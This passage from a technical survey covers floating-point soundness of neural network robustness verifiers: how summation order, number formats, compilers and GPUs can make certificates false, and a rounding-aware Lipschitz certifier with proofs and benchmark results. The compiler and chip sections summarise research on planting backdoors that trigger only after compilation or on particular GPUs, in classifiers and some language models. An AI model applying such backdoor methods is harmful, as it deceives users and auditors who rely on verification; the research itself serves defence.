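False certificates matter most when the network's supplier benefits from them. Jia and Rinard describe a buyer who uses a verifier to decide whether to accept an untrusted network. Voráček and Hein imagine a company that fakes robustness for a regulator, as car makers once faked emissions tests. Someone who trains and certifies their own float32 image classifier faces much less risk. Large constants could presumably also arise by accident, though, for example from unscaled input data.

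Inspecting the weights would reveal the problem in these networks, because a bias of a million is easy to notice. But the largest harmless constant depends on the margins, the number format and the layers that follow, so a reliable check needs a bound on the rounding error. Murray's repaired certificate includes such a bound, and it rejects every false certificate from both searches.

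## Certificates that fail when the hardware or software changes

The same weights can produce different outputs on two computers, and Szász and colleagues argue that this undermines the guarantees of every verifier they know of, including those that round carefully. The latter compute guaranteed bounds on the network's exact output, but the running network's floating-point output can fall outside those bounds if the computer uses a different number format from the verifier or adds numbers in a different order.

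### The deployed verification problem

Szász and colleagues write r(x; θ, E) for the set of outputs that a network with weights θ has a probability above zero of producing on input x in an environment E. The environment includes everything that can affect the result, such as the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. They use a set because some environments are unpredictable. For example, a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run.

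Suppose the network outputs its margins directly. The deployed verification problem is then to prove that

z ≥ 0 for every x′ in D and every z in r(x′; θ, E),

where D contains the inputs within ε of x that the environment can represent. The usual problem has the exact output in place of z, and D contains every real-valued input within ε. A proof of either statement doesn't prove the other. Rounding can make a positive margin negative, and it can also turn a slightly negative margin into 0, which satisfies the condition. Floating-point soundness in this sense is relative to a whole environment, of which the format is only one part.

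### Interval arithmetic and the order of addition

Szász and colleagues base their proofs on the sum of a few fixed numbers. Every network contains sums, so any problem with sums also affects networks. The order of a sum here includes its grouping, so (a + b) + (c + d) and ((a + b) + c) + d count as different orders.

Their Proposition 6.1 gives the conditions under which interval arithmetic with outward rounding is safe. The computed interval contains the exact sum regardless of the order of addition. It also contains the computer's floating-point sum if the computer adds in the same order, because the two input intervals at every addition contain the computer's intermediate results, and rounding the ends outwards leaves room for the computer's rounding. If the order can vary, the verifier can still get safe bounds by following the order that gives the smallest floating-point result for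 the lower bound and the order that gives the largest for the upper bound.

Other summation orders can fail (Proposition 6.2). Take the numbers 1, 1 and 2²⁴ in float32. A verifier that adds the two 1s first gets exactly 2 and then exactly 2²⁴ + 2, so its interval contains only 2²⁴ + 2. A computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s one at a time rounds back to 2²⁴ each time, so its result is outside the interval. If the network then subtracts 2²⁴ and 1, the verifier proves that the margin is 1, but the computer gets −1.

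Proposition 6.3 rules out an obvious shortcut, which is to sort the numbers from largest to smallest in the hope of finding the smallest result. Sorting the other way doesn't work either, as these two sums show:

| Numbers (float32) | Exact sum | Smallest first | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ + 2 | 2²⁴ + 2 | 2²⁴ |
| 1.25, 1.25, 1.25, 2²⁴ | 2²⁴ + 3.75 | 2²⁴ + 4 | 2²⁴ + 6 |

Starting with the largest number gives the smaller result for one sum and the larger result for the other. Szász and colleagues conjecture that finding the worst order is NP-hard in general, which would make an efficient method unlikely. They support this with an earlier proof that a similar problem, finding the order with the smallest worst-case error when the numbers have mixed signs, is NP-hard.

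More elaborate bound-propagation methods have the same problem. For a sum of constants, DeepPoly and CROWN reduce to interval arithmetic. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, widens its intervals slightly at each addition, enough to cover the sum of 1, 1 and 2²⁴. With nine 1s instead of two, its lower bound is about 2²⁴ + 4, but a computer that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the 1s one at a time still gets 2²⁴.

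### A test of ten verifier configurations

To test this, Szász and colleagues altered an MNIST network in five ways. Each altered network classifies 98.11% of the test images correctly when it works normally, but four of the five scored 0.11% in at least one environment. One network fails in float32 and works in float64, and another does the opposite. The other three depend on the order of addition and pose increasingly hard problems for a verifier.

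They ran the order-dependent networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries (PyTorch and Flux), CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. Changing only the batch size could switch the behaviour. With PyTorch on a GPU, the easiest of the three networks scored 0.11% on single images and 98.11% on batches of ten. With Flux on a CPU, it was the other way round.

They then ran ten verifier configurations on the networks, including MIPVerify, DeepPoly, DeepZ and several versions of CROWN. A configuration passed if it certified none of the first 100 test images.

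| What the behaviour depends on | Environments where the network failed | Configurations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Format | all those with the chosen format | 0 of 10 |
| Order, easiest case | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order, intermediate case | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order, hardest case | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

The format test gave each verifier a network that fails in the format the verifier doesn't use. This mismatch is common. Nine of the ten configurations computed in float64, while networks usually run in float32.

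The result for the hardest case is weaker evidence, because that network worked normally in all eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried, so the verifiers' certificates for it were not false in any of them. They argue that a sound verifier should still allow for every order of operations that a complex environment might use, because listing them all is very hard. That requirement is fair unless the certificate is limited to one specified environment.

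### A bound that holds for every order

A verifier doesn't need to find the worst order if it can bound the error of all orders at once. The standard bound for dot products, γₙ times the sum of the absolute values of the products, does this for any known format. For the float32 sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, it gives

γ₃ × (2²⁴ + 1 + 2²⁴) ≈ 3 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 6.

The exact sum is 1, so the bound allows any computed result from about −5 to 7, but the only possible results are 0 and 1. If the network's class depends on which of them occurs, a certifier that uses this bound can't exclude either, so it doesn't certify. The same formula allows errors of about 3 and 4 for the two sums in the earlier table, where the largest actual errors are 2 and 2.25.

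Even if finding the worst order is NP-hard, a verifier can still be sound for floating-point arithmetic, but an efficient one probably has to overestimate the error and lose some valid certificates. Murray builds his certifier on this bound. His machine-checked proof covers only left-to-right addition, and for other orders he relies on a standard textbook result.

The objection about unknown formats remains, because covering every format with a single bound isn't practical. A bound for a coarse format also covers finer formats that store the same weights, since rounding errors only get smaller, but at float16 the bound is so loose that Murray's certifier certifies nothing.

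The bound also doesn't cover kernels (the low-level routines that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication) that compute different products, such as Winograd convolution. Murray leaves fused operators, hardware-specific kernels and reduced-precision accelerators to future work. According to its manual, the ERAN toolkit, which contains DeepPoly and DeepZ, is sound even in unpredictable environments, but Szász and colleagues reject that claim.

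### Reordering in networks that nobody altered

The networks in these tests were built to fail, but Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) studied how much the order of addition matters for ordinary networks in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. On a GPU, many parallel threads may add to the same total in whatever order they finish. When the researchers repeatedly added up a million numbers on one GPU, the correlation between the orders of two runs was between 0.31 and 0.70, where 1 would mean the same order. Running another program on the GPU or dividing it into virtual partitions changed the orders further, but limiting its power had little effect.

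They then trained 100 copies of a graph neural network, which classifies items using the links between them, and tested each copy on 500 items. With a fixed order of addition, the copies classified 405 items correctly on average. With the usual unpredictable order, the average was still 405, even though they ran each copy 10,000 times and counted an item as misclassified if any run got it wrong. Searching for the worst possible order reduced the average to 402.

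The effect was larger on inputs that an attack had already pushed towards the decision boundary. For one such attack, the network classified 326 inputs correctly with the fixed order and 309 under the worst-case search. The search allows any order, so 309 may be too pessimistic, but a specially chosen workload on the same GPU reduced the number to 313 in actual runs. Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that robustness tests that ignore the order of addition can overestimate accuracy by up to 4.6%.

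Repeating a test is a poor way to find such failures. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues systematically tried different orders of operations for a simple linear classifier, the range of outputs was more than three times as wide as the range from 1,000 runs on a GPU.

### Compilers and chips

Before deployment, developers often use a compiler to translate a network into a faster program for a particular chip. The compiler may reorder operations, merge them or compute parts of them in advance. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, give a small example in which a compiler turns

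((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 into 0.1x + 0.2.

The two formulas are equal in real arithmetic, but the compiled program has a new constant and fewer roundings. So a rounding bound for the original program doesn't automatically apply to the compiled one, and a verifier would have to analyse the compiled program itself.

Chen and colleagues compared three networks before and after compilation, using three compilers on both a CPU and a GPU. The outputs changed in all 18 combinations, always by less than 10⁻⁶, and the predicted class stayed the same on all 100 test images. The class can still change when two scores are nearly tied. Chen and colleagues searched for such cases in 100 of the most downloaded models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. In 31 of these models, they found input patterns that nobody had planted and for which compilation changes the prediction. They also showed that a malicious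 supplier can prepare a model that behaves normally until an unmodified compiler processes it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?*, produced similar changes in seven open language models.

Agreement on 100 images is weak evidence that compilation is harmless. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProCerDCL* that a test on 100 random inputs has a 37% chance of missing an error that affects 1% of inputs. Their tool compares the classes that the original and compiled networks assign to random inputs near a chosen one, until it has enough evidence that the probability of a difference is below or above a set limit. With a limit of one in a thousand, it accepted 817 of 840 cases, rejected 4 and left 19 undecided.

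The method assumes that each program always gives the same answer to the same input, so it doesn't suit nondeterministic environments. It also can't extend a robustness certificate to the compiled network. A certificate has to cover every input within ε, and an attacker could search for the rare inputs on which the two programs disagree.

Moving a network to another chip has similar effects. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, summed the squared entries of a 100 × 100 matrix whose entries are all 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an NVIDIA A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. They could also alter an image classifier so that it assigned different classes to a chosen image on two types of GPU. This worked in over 94% of attempts for almost every pair of GPU types they tried, and the altered classifiers kept a median of 99.8% of their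 original performance.

Changing the batch size stopped some of these attacks but left others fully effective. Running the float32 models in mixed precision reduced the success rate to between 10% and 25%. One step of further training removed at least 94% of the planted failures, but it changes the weights, so any existing certificate would no longer apply.

### The implementation gap

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a verifier analyses and the program that runs. Most verifiers read the network from a file in a standard format called ONNX. The file lists the operations but not the order of the additions within them. ONNX has no formal definition of what each operation computes, and its documentation describes convolution in one sentence without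 a formula. Developers usually convert the original network to ONNX without proving that the two match, and most papers on verification assume that a guarantee about the ONNX version carries over to the original.

Cordeiro and colleagues list seven reasons why results vary between platforms. The first six are the order of addition, parallel execution, automatic choice of algorithms, software that merges layers while the network is running, mathematical libraries that round differently, and hidden details in the code. For example, adding the same number to every score doesn't change the result of softmax in exact arithmetic, so a library may shift the scores to avoid overflow. The seventh reason, randomness during training, doesn't affect a certificate because the weights are already fixed.

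The γₙ error bound holds for a dot product computed in any order, so their conclusion that nobody can verify a floating-point network without knowing the order of all its operations is too strong. But a verifier still has to know which dot products the program computes and in what format, and an ONNX file doesn't determine this.

### Fixing the order of operations

One remedy is to have the network always use the same order of operations and to verify it in that order. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation is then sound for the deployed network if it also follows the environment's number format and rounding rules. A known order can also allow a much tighter error bound, as with pairwise summation.

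A verifier that ignores rounding can issue a false certificate even when the order of operations is fixed. The network y₁ = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴ allows only one order, but its real-arithmetic certificate is false in float32 on every run. Schlögl and colleagues also found that CPU results can be repeatable on one machine but differ on another.

Fixing the order of additions slowed Thinking Machines Lab's matrix routines by about 20%, which is the best available measurement of the slowdown. That seems acceptable for a classifier whose errors are dangerous, but the figure comes from language models and may not apply to classifiers. The programming effort can be a bigger obstacle. *TAO* objects that fixed orders mean giving up well-developed libraries from chip makers and redesigning parallel sums by hand. Shanmugavelu and colleagues replaced the unpredictable additions in their graph networks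 for a comparison, but they doubt that this would work in general without losing features or speed.

*TAO* instead accepts any result within a set tolerance, and its monitoring added only about 0.3% to the response time of a language model with eight billion parameters. Its measured tolerances for transformers are 100 to 1,000 times tighter than worst-case bounds, but they describe the errors seen in calibration runs, so they can't replace a bound in a proof. *TAO* also serves a different purpose by checking that a service ran the model it promised.

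Networks that compute with integers avoid much of the problem, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. Cordeiro and colleagues suggest such networks as a partial remedy. These networks usually store numbers as 8-bit integers and need different verifiers, based on integer programming or on logic about individual bits. Converting a network to integers also changes it, so the proof has to be about the integer version.

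## Adding a rounding-error bound to a Lipschitz certificate

The check margin > L·ε accounts for how much the exact network's margin can change within ε, but it ignores rounding in the running network. Murray adds a bound on the deviation between the running network and the exact one that holds for every input in the ball. He keeps the real-arithmetic constant L because a floating-point network has no useful Lipschitz constant of its own. An input is certified only if its margin exceeds L·ε by more than rounding could reduce that margin.

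The certifier works through the layers in order. At each layer, it bounds the size of the incoming numbers, checks that nothing can overflow, and then bounds the deviation of the layer's output.

### Activation radii and the overflow check

The radius r_ℓ is an upper bound on the length of layer ℓ's exact output for every input in the ball. It starts from r₀ = ‖x‖₂ + ε and follows the magnitude recurrence

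r_ℓ = L(φ_ℓ)·(‖W_ℓ‖₂·r_{ℓ−1} + ‖b_ℓ‖₂).

Only this step relies on φ(0) = 0. If an activation function requires the extra term for φ(0), the later steps can use the resulting larger radius unchanged.

The vectors computed in floating point differ slightly from the exact ones. If D_{ℓ−1} bounds the deviation of layer ℓ−1's output, then by the triangle inequality the computed output has length at most r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1}. The network receives the input x exactly, so D₀ = 0.

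Overflow comes next, because the rounding-error model only holds for finite results. Let F be the largest finite number in the format. For each layer, the certifier computes

- M = (largest absolute weight)·(r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1}), which no single product can exceed in size, and
- S = (length of the longest row of W_ℓ)·(r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1}), which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at least the sum of the absolute values of any neuron's products.

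It then requires that

M < F and S·(1 + γₙ) + (largest absolute bias) + a < F,

where n is the number of inputs to the layer, γₙ is the dot-product error factor, and a is a minute allowance for subnormal products.

S uses absolute values because a sum can overflow even when its final result is small. For example, 60,000 + 60,000 − 60,000 can overflow in float16. The absolute values add up to 180,000, so the check correctly fails. The bias addition needs no separate rounding factor because F is itself a floating-point number, and rounding to nearest cannot turn a number below F into one above it.

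The overflow check at layer ℓ uses the deviation bound from layer ℓ−1, and the deviation bound at layer ℓ assumes that layer ℓ has passed the overflow check. The two calculations must therefore alternate, with each step using only results already computed.

### How the deviation grows from layer to layer

Suppose the exact vector z reaches a layer in the ideal network, and the running network has ẑ instead, with ‖ẑ − z‖₂ ≤ D. Before the activation function, the layer's computed result can differ from the exact Wz + b for four reasons:

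1. The layer multiplies the existing deviation by W, which gives at most ‖W‖₂·D.
2. The dot products round, which adds at most γₙ·‖|W|‖₂·‖ẑ‖₂. Here |W| is the matrix of the absolute values of the weights.
3. The bias addition rounds, which adds at most u·((1 + γₙ)·‖|W|‖₂·‖ẑ‖₂ + ‖b‖₂), plus a minute amount for the subnormal error it rounds again.
4. Some products may be subnormal, which adds at most a·√m in a layer with m neurons.

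The activation function then multiplies the total error by at most L(φ), because it is pointwise and Lipschitz. Murray assumes that the computer evaluates the function exactly, so it adds no error of its own.

The absolute values matter because rounding errors don't cancel when the products do. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) has spectral norm √2 ≈ 1.41, but taking absolute values makes both rows (1, 1) and raises the norm to 2. In a large layer with weights of mixed sign, the two norms can differ much more.

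Replacing ‖ẑ‖₂ with r_{ℓ−1} + D_{ℓ−1} and collecting terms gives the recursion

D_ℓ = α_ℓ·D_{ℓ−1} + β_ℓ(r_{ℓ−1}),

with

α_ℓ = L(φ_ℓ)·(‖W_ℓ‖₂ + κₙ·‖|W_ℓ|‖₂),

β_ℓ(r) = L(φ_ℓ)·(κₙ·‖|W_ℓ|‖₂·r + u·‖b_ℓ‖₂ + (1 + u)·a·√m),

κₙ = γₙ + u·(1 + γₙ).

The amplification factor α_ℓ measures how much the layer can magnify errors from earlier layers. In float32 it is only slightly larger than the layer's ordinary Lipschitz bound. The fresh error β_ℓ comes from the layer's own rounding and grows with the size of the numbers the layer handles. The combined factor κₙ is γₙ₊₁ because adding the bias causes one more rounding after the n in the dot product.

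Unrolling the recursion gives D_ℓ as a sum in which the error introduced by each layer is multiplied by the amplification factors of all the layers after it. The bound D_ℓ holds for every input in the ball because r_ℓ does.

### From deviation to a certificate

The last layer computes scores, and a certificate is about the difference between two of them. Let wᵢ and wⱼ be the last layer's rows for the winning class i and a competing class j. If D and r are the deviation bound and the radius for the layer before, the computed margin differs from the exact one by at most

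E = (‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ + κₙ·‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖₂)·D + κₙ·‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖₂·r + u·(|bᵢ| + |bⱼ|) + 2(1 + u)·a.

The first norm contains the difference of the rows, as in the Lipschitz constant, because errors from earlier layers reach both scores and can partly cancel. The other norms contain the sum of the rows' absolute values, because the computer computes the two scores separately and their new rounding errors may have opposite signs.

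Write m for the exact margin and m̂ for the margin of the running network. The certifier sees m̂(x) and has to show that m̂(x′) is positive for every x′ within ε of x. Three inequalities connect them:

m(x) ≥ m̂(x) − E_centre

m(x′) ≥ m(x) − L·ε

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E_ball

Adding them up gives the certificate. The running network assigns every input in the ball to class i if, for every competing class,

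m̂(x) − L·ε − (E_centre + E_ball) > 0.

The bound needs two error terms because L describes only the exact network, so the argument must pass from the floating-point network to the exact one at x, and back at x′. E_centre covers the possibility that rounding made the margin at x look too large. It uses r₀ = ‖x‖₂, since x is a single known input. E_ball covers the possibility that rounding makes the margin at x′ too small, and uses r₀ = ‖x‖₂ + ε.

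The new certificate rejects an unsafe input for the network y₁ = ReLU(x + 2²⁴) − 2²⁴, y₂ = 0.5. At x = 1, float32 predicts class 2 with a margin of 0.5, and L·ε is 0.25 for ε = 0.25, so the old check would pass. The large constants make the first layer's fresh error about 1 and the last layer's about 3. E_centre and E_ball are therefore about 4 each, and 0.5 − 0.25 − 8 is far below zero. The bound is loose, since the actual deviation near x = 1 is at most 1, but the rejection is correct because the prediction changes within the ball.

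### The two-neuron network in float32

The network with scores ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(4x₂) has a margin of 1 at x = (3, 0.5) and a margin Lipschitz constant of 4√2 ≈ 5.66. This example uses ε = 0.1. Each neuron has two inputs, so κ₂ is about 3u, or 1.79 × 10⁻⁷. The network has no biases, and the subnormal terms are negligible.

In the first layer, both W and |W| have norm 4. The fresh error is 4 × 1.79 × 10⁻⁷ × r₀, and no error carries over from earlier layers. In the last layer, wᵢ − wⱼ = (1, −1) and |wᵢ| + |wⱼ| = (1, 1), both of length √2.

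| | At x alone | Over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Radius r₀ | 3.04 | 3.14 |
| Deviation D₁ of the hidden vector | 2.18 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Radius r₁ | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| Margin error from D₁ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.18 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Margin error from the last layer's rounding | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.18 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total E | 6.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.36 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two totals add up to about 1.25 × 10⁻⁵, so the certificate requires

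1 − 0.566 − 0.0000125 > 0,

which holds easily. The largest radius that passes shrinks by about two millionths from its real-arithmetic value of 0.177. In float16 the error term would be about 0.10, and the input would still get its certificate at ε = 0.1.

The network multiplies only by 0, 1 and 4 and adds only zeros, all of which float32 does exactly, so the actual deviation is 0. The bound is small but not 0 because it has to cover the worst deviation that any weights of this size could cause.

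### Measuring the deviation before deployment

Developers often want to know how robust a network is on a test set before they release it. At that stage, they have time to run it again in float64, whose unit roundoff is about 540 million times smaller than float32's. Murray uses this second run to replace part of the worst-case bound with a measurement.

Let ẑ(x) be the last hidden vector in the float32 run and ẑ⁶⁴(x) the same vector in the float64 run. The float64 vector is not exact either, but the recursion gives a very small bound D⁶⁴ on its deviation. By the triangle inequality, the float32 vector's deviation at x is at most

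‖ẑ(x) − ẑ⁶⁴(x)‖₂ + D⁶⁴.

The certifier uses this number instead of D to compute E_centre. In the two-neuron network, the two runs agree exactly, so the bound on the hidden vector's deviation at x falls from 2.18 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The last layer's rounding term remains, and the total error term falls from 12.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 9.4 × 10⁻⁶.

E_ball still needs a worst-case bound because nobody can measure the deviation at every other input in the ball. But the recursion accepts any valid radii, and measurement can also tighten those. For any input within ε of x, the length of a layer's vector is at most its float64 length at x, plus D⁶⁴, plus ε times the product bound up to that layer. The hidden vector at (3, 0.5) is (3, 2), with length 3.61, so its radius over the ball is 3.61 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.01 instead of 12.6. Using such radii for both error terms reduces the total to 5.1 millionths.

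Murray uses the name Hybrid-Centre for the version that measures only the deviation at x, and Measured-Radii for the tightest version. The standard version needs no second run, so a deployed system can use it on each new input as it arrives.

The certificate can apply to computers other than the one used for the measurement, because the measurement only helps bound the exact margin at x, which is the same on every computer. E_ball covers any execution that follows the rounding model, including one that adds the products in a different order.

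### Results on six networks

Murray evaluated the certifier on Tobler and colleagues' three image networks and three that he trained himself. Two of these classify handwritten characters from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters. The ByClass version of EMNIST has 62 classes and the Balanced version has 47. The table gives verified robust accuracy for float32 execution.

| Dataset | ε | Real arithmetic | Standard | Hybrid-Centre | Measured-Radii |
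|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.28% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 78.94% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST-ByClass | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.97% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST-Balanced | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 69.74% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 25.57% | 27.52% |

The real-arithmetic column is an upper bound, since the new check only subtracts from the old one. On the four character and clothing networks, the standard version is within three percentage points of this bound and the best version is within 1.2. On CIFAR-10, the standard version loses more than half of the verified robust accuracy, and measurement recovers a little over half of that loss.

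The sixth network, HIGGS-1024, classifies particle collisions from 28 measured quantities and has five hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. Its verified robust accuracy in real arithmetic is 62.7% at ε = 0.1. Allowing for rounding lowers this accuracy by 5.93 percentage points in the standard version and by at most 1.4 in the best version.

At float64, every version certifies exactly the same inputs as the real-arithmetic certifier, so the guarantee's only drawback on these networks is some extra computing time.

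Most of the lost float32 certificates were probably true. Murray's search from ordinary test images found no float32 counterexample to any real-arithmetic certificate for the unaltered CIFAR-10 network at this radius. The 19-point drop therefore comes mainly from requiring a proof that accounts for rounding, and it is a poor measure of how often rounding would change an answer.

On a laptop processor, the standard version of the certifier takes between 2 and 8 milliseconds per input, and Measured-Radii takes between 5 and 16. The one-off calculation of the norms takes longest for HIGGS-1024, at a little over three minutes. Each extra class adds little work, and the 62-class network takes less time per input than HIGGS-1024, which has two classes.

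### Why CIFAR-10 loses so much

Whether a certificate still holds once rounding error is included depends on the size of E relative to L·ε. *LAMP* (2026), which deals with low-precision arithmetic in language models, notes that worst-case rounding-error bounds grow exponentially with network depth. Murray's D_ℓ can also grow this way, because it multiplies one amplification factor after another. But L contains the same product of spectral norms, so the product cancels when E is compared with L·ε.

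For a ReLU network without biases, leaving out products of small errors, the formulas simplify to

E/(L·ε) ≈ (r₀/ε)·Σ κ·s,

where the sum runs over the layers. The factor s is ‖|W|‖₂/‖W‖₂ for a hidden layer, and ‖|wᵢ| + |wⱼ|‖₂/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂ for the last one. Depth adds terms to a sum here instead of multiplying them. The other factor, r₀/ε, is the length of the input compared with the radius.

The ratio of input length to radius is high for CIFAR-10. A photograph with every value at half brightness has length 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 27.7, which is 197 times the radius of 0.141. Images of handwritten characters are mostly black, so they have shorter lengths. One with 100 fully white pixels has length 10, which is only 33 times the radius of 0.3. Rounding errors are proportional to the length of the whole image, while L·ε depends only on the radius, so a long input with a small radius needs a much larger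 margin relative to L·ε.

The EMNIST-ByClass and CIFAR-10 networks have the same hidden layers, with 512 neurons, then 256, then six layers of 128. In the standard version, the EMNIST-ByClass network loses only 0.8 percentage points and the CIFAR-10 network loses 19.0, so the hidden architecture can't be the cause of the larger loss. The CIFAR-10 network does have a wider first layer, with 3,072 inputs instead of 784. Summing κ over all the layers gives about 4,600u for CIFAR-10 and 2,300u for EMNIST-ByClass. If the factors s are similar, then for the sample images above, the relative error term is about twelve times as large on CIFAR-10, mostly because of r₀/ε.

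Architecture does have some effect. Murray trained four HIGGS networks that differ only in hidden-layer width. As the width rose from 128 to 1,024, the standard version's loss of accepted inputs grew from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points, although the real-arithmetic certifier accepted close to 82.5% of inputs at every width. Measured-Radii recovered between 77% and 83% of the loss. It recovers less on CIFAR-10, probably because so much of the rounding happens in the first layer. The radius in that layer is ‖x‖₂ + ε, which measurement cannot reduce.

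The CIFAR-10 network also has little margin, because its Lipschitz constant is a loose bound even in real arithmetic. Strong attacks changed the class of 3,342 of the 10,000 test images within the standard radius, so as many as 66.6% of the images could be robust, but the real-arithmetic certifier accepts only 46.1%. A tighter constant would leave more margin for the rounding term.

### False certificates, altered networks and float16

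Murray tested the new certifier on the 240 false certificates from his first search, and it rejected all of them. There were 30 for each combination of the three original image networks with float16, float32 and float64, excluding CIFAR-10 in float16. For MNIST and Fashion MNIST he used tighter norm bounds than usual, which made the test harder because a certifier accepts more with tighter bounds.

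The theorem already implies this result, so the test checks only the program. The float16 cases add little to that check because the program also rejects every ordinary test image at float16.

It also certifies nothing for the networks with large cancelling constants, so it rejects all their known false certificates. In the altered MNIST network, each of the 128 neurons in the last hidden layer has a bias of 10⁶. The bias vector has length 1.13 × 10⁷, and the radius must be at least that large. With κ₁₂₈ ≈ 7.7 × 10⁻⁶, the output layer's rounding term is about 87 times the length of |wᵢ| + |wⱼ|, and it is counted once for the centre and once for the ball. To outweigh that total, the useful part of the hidden vector, without the constants, would have to be longer than about 170. The magnitude bound includes the constants, so the certifier needs no special rule about suspicious weights.

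This probably also means rejecting many inputs on which the altered networks' predictions are stable, since the attack refuted only a small share of their certificates.

For ordinary networks at float16, the overflow check succeeds but the certificate fails everywhere. For MNIST, the first layer's κ is about 0.47. With a length-to-radius ratio of 33, that layer alone contributes more than 15 times L·ε to E at the centre and the same again over the ball, so an image would need a margin more than 30 times what real arithmetic requires. Measuring the error at the centre can remove that share, but the ball's share alone is still too large for the certificate to succeed. For CIFAR-10, κ exceeds 3, so the certificate is not worth attempting.

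This is a problem because rounding causes the largest errors in low-precision formats. To get around it, Murray suggests modeling chips that multiply float16 numbers but add the products in float32. Numerical analysts have already derived error bounds for this kind of arithmetic.

### What the proof covers

Murray checked the recursion, the overflow conditions, the certificate and the measuring methods in the proof assistant Rocq. The proofs build on LAProof, a library of theorems about floating-point linear algebra. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the library as containing error bounds for dot, matrix-vector and matrix products, under a rounding model that includes underflow. Murray also assumes nine standard properties of the spectral norm without proof, such as ‖A + B‖₂ ≤ ‖A‖₂ + ‖B‖₂ and ‖AᵀA‖₂ = ‖A‖₂².

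The proofs don't cover the Python program that does the certifying. It uses exact fractions for everything except the norms. Its real-arithmetic results match those of Tobler and colleagues' verified program, but that comparison can't test the rounding terms, because the older program has none.

Murray used the AI tool Claude Code to write both the Rocq proofs and the Python program. This hardly matters for the proofs, because Rocq checks every step. A person still has to confirm that the definitions and theorems are the intended ones, and Murray audited those by hand. Only audits and tests support the Python program's correctness.

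The theory also requires the network to use a known format with rounding to nearest, and ordinary dot products rather than, say, Winograd convolution or a chip's own reduced-precision routines. Murray tested his own platform against the theory's floating-point model one operation at a time. For software that flushes subnormal numbers to zero, he derived larger error constants that make the certificate valid with or without flushing, but he did this on paper and has not checked them in Rocq.

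### Extending it to other layers and activation functions

The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks, but the theory works for any weight matrices and any activation function that meets Murray's four assumptions. A zero-padded convolution is multiplication by a matrix, so the theory probably covers it too, given an upper bound on the matrix's spectral norm. Certificates for the largest change to any coordinate would need different matrix norms throughout.

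Murray expects sigmoids, batch normalisation and residual connections to each add one term to his proven bounds. He leaves the terms to future work, but their approximate form isn't hard to derive.

For a sigmoid, the computer returns φ(t)·(1 + δ) instead of φ(t). In the error model of Beuzeville and colleagues, |δ| is at most ℓu, and El arar and colleagues likewise give the activation function an error factor separate from that of the dot products. Sigmoid outputs lie between 0 and 1, so a layer of m sigmoids would add at most

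ℓ·u·√m

to D_ℓ, plus a minute amount for subnormal results. With ℓ = 2 and 128 neurons, that is 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ in float32. The radii would also need their term for φ(0) = 1/2.

A guaranteed ℓ is hard to find. Intel's *CUDA vs OpenCL math builtin precision* quotes NVIDIA's programming guide, which says that its error bounds for mathematical functions come from extensive but not exhaustive tests and "are not guaranteed bounds". A certificate that took ℓ from that guide would depend on those tests. In float32, a function of one variable has only about four billion possible inputs, so all of them can be tested. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* does this for several libraries, so its float32 figures are true upper bounds for the versions it tested. Float64 has far too many inputs to test exhaustively, so the paper's float64 figures are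 only the largest errors its search found.

Batch normalisation, after training, multiplies each neuron's value by a fixed number c and adds a fixed number d. If developers merge these numbers into the weights and biases before certification, the certifier simply analyses the merged network and needs no new term. If the running network performs the two operations separately, both round. For a vector v, they add an error of at most about

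u·(2·|c|·‖v‖₂ + ‖d‖₂),

where |c| is the largest multiplier in the layer and ‖d‖₂ is the length of the vector of added numbers. Software that subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation in separate steps rounds more often and needs a larger factor than 2.

A residual connection computes z + g(z), where g is a block of layers. The deviations of the two parts may point in the same direction, so their bounds add up. The final addition then rounds once per coordinate, which contributes at most

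u·(‖ẑ‖₂ + ‖ĝ‖₂),

with ẑ and ĝ the computed vectors. That term is tiny in float32, so the fast growth of the product bound is likely to be the bigger obstacle for such networks.

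## Verifiers that model floating-point arithmetic directly

Murray's certifier analyses the network in exact arithmetic, then subtracts a single allowance for rounding error from the margin. Other verifiers account for rounding during the analysis. A bound-propagation method can widen its intervals at every step to cover rounding error, a solver can include rounding in its constraints, and a program verifier can check the network's code one operation at a time. So far, verifiers that model the actual operations more closely can handle only smaller networks.

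### Widening every product

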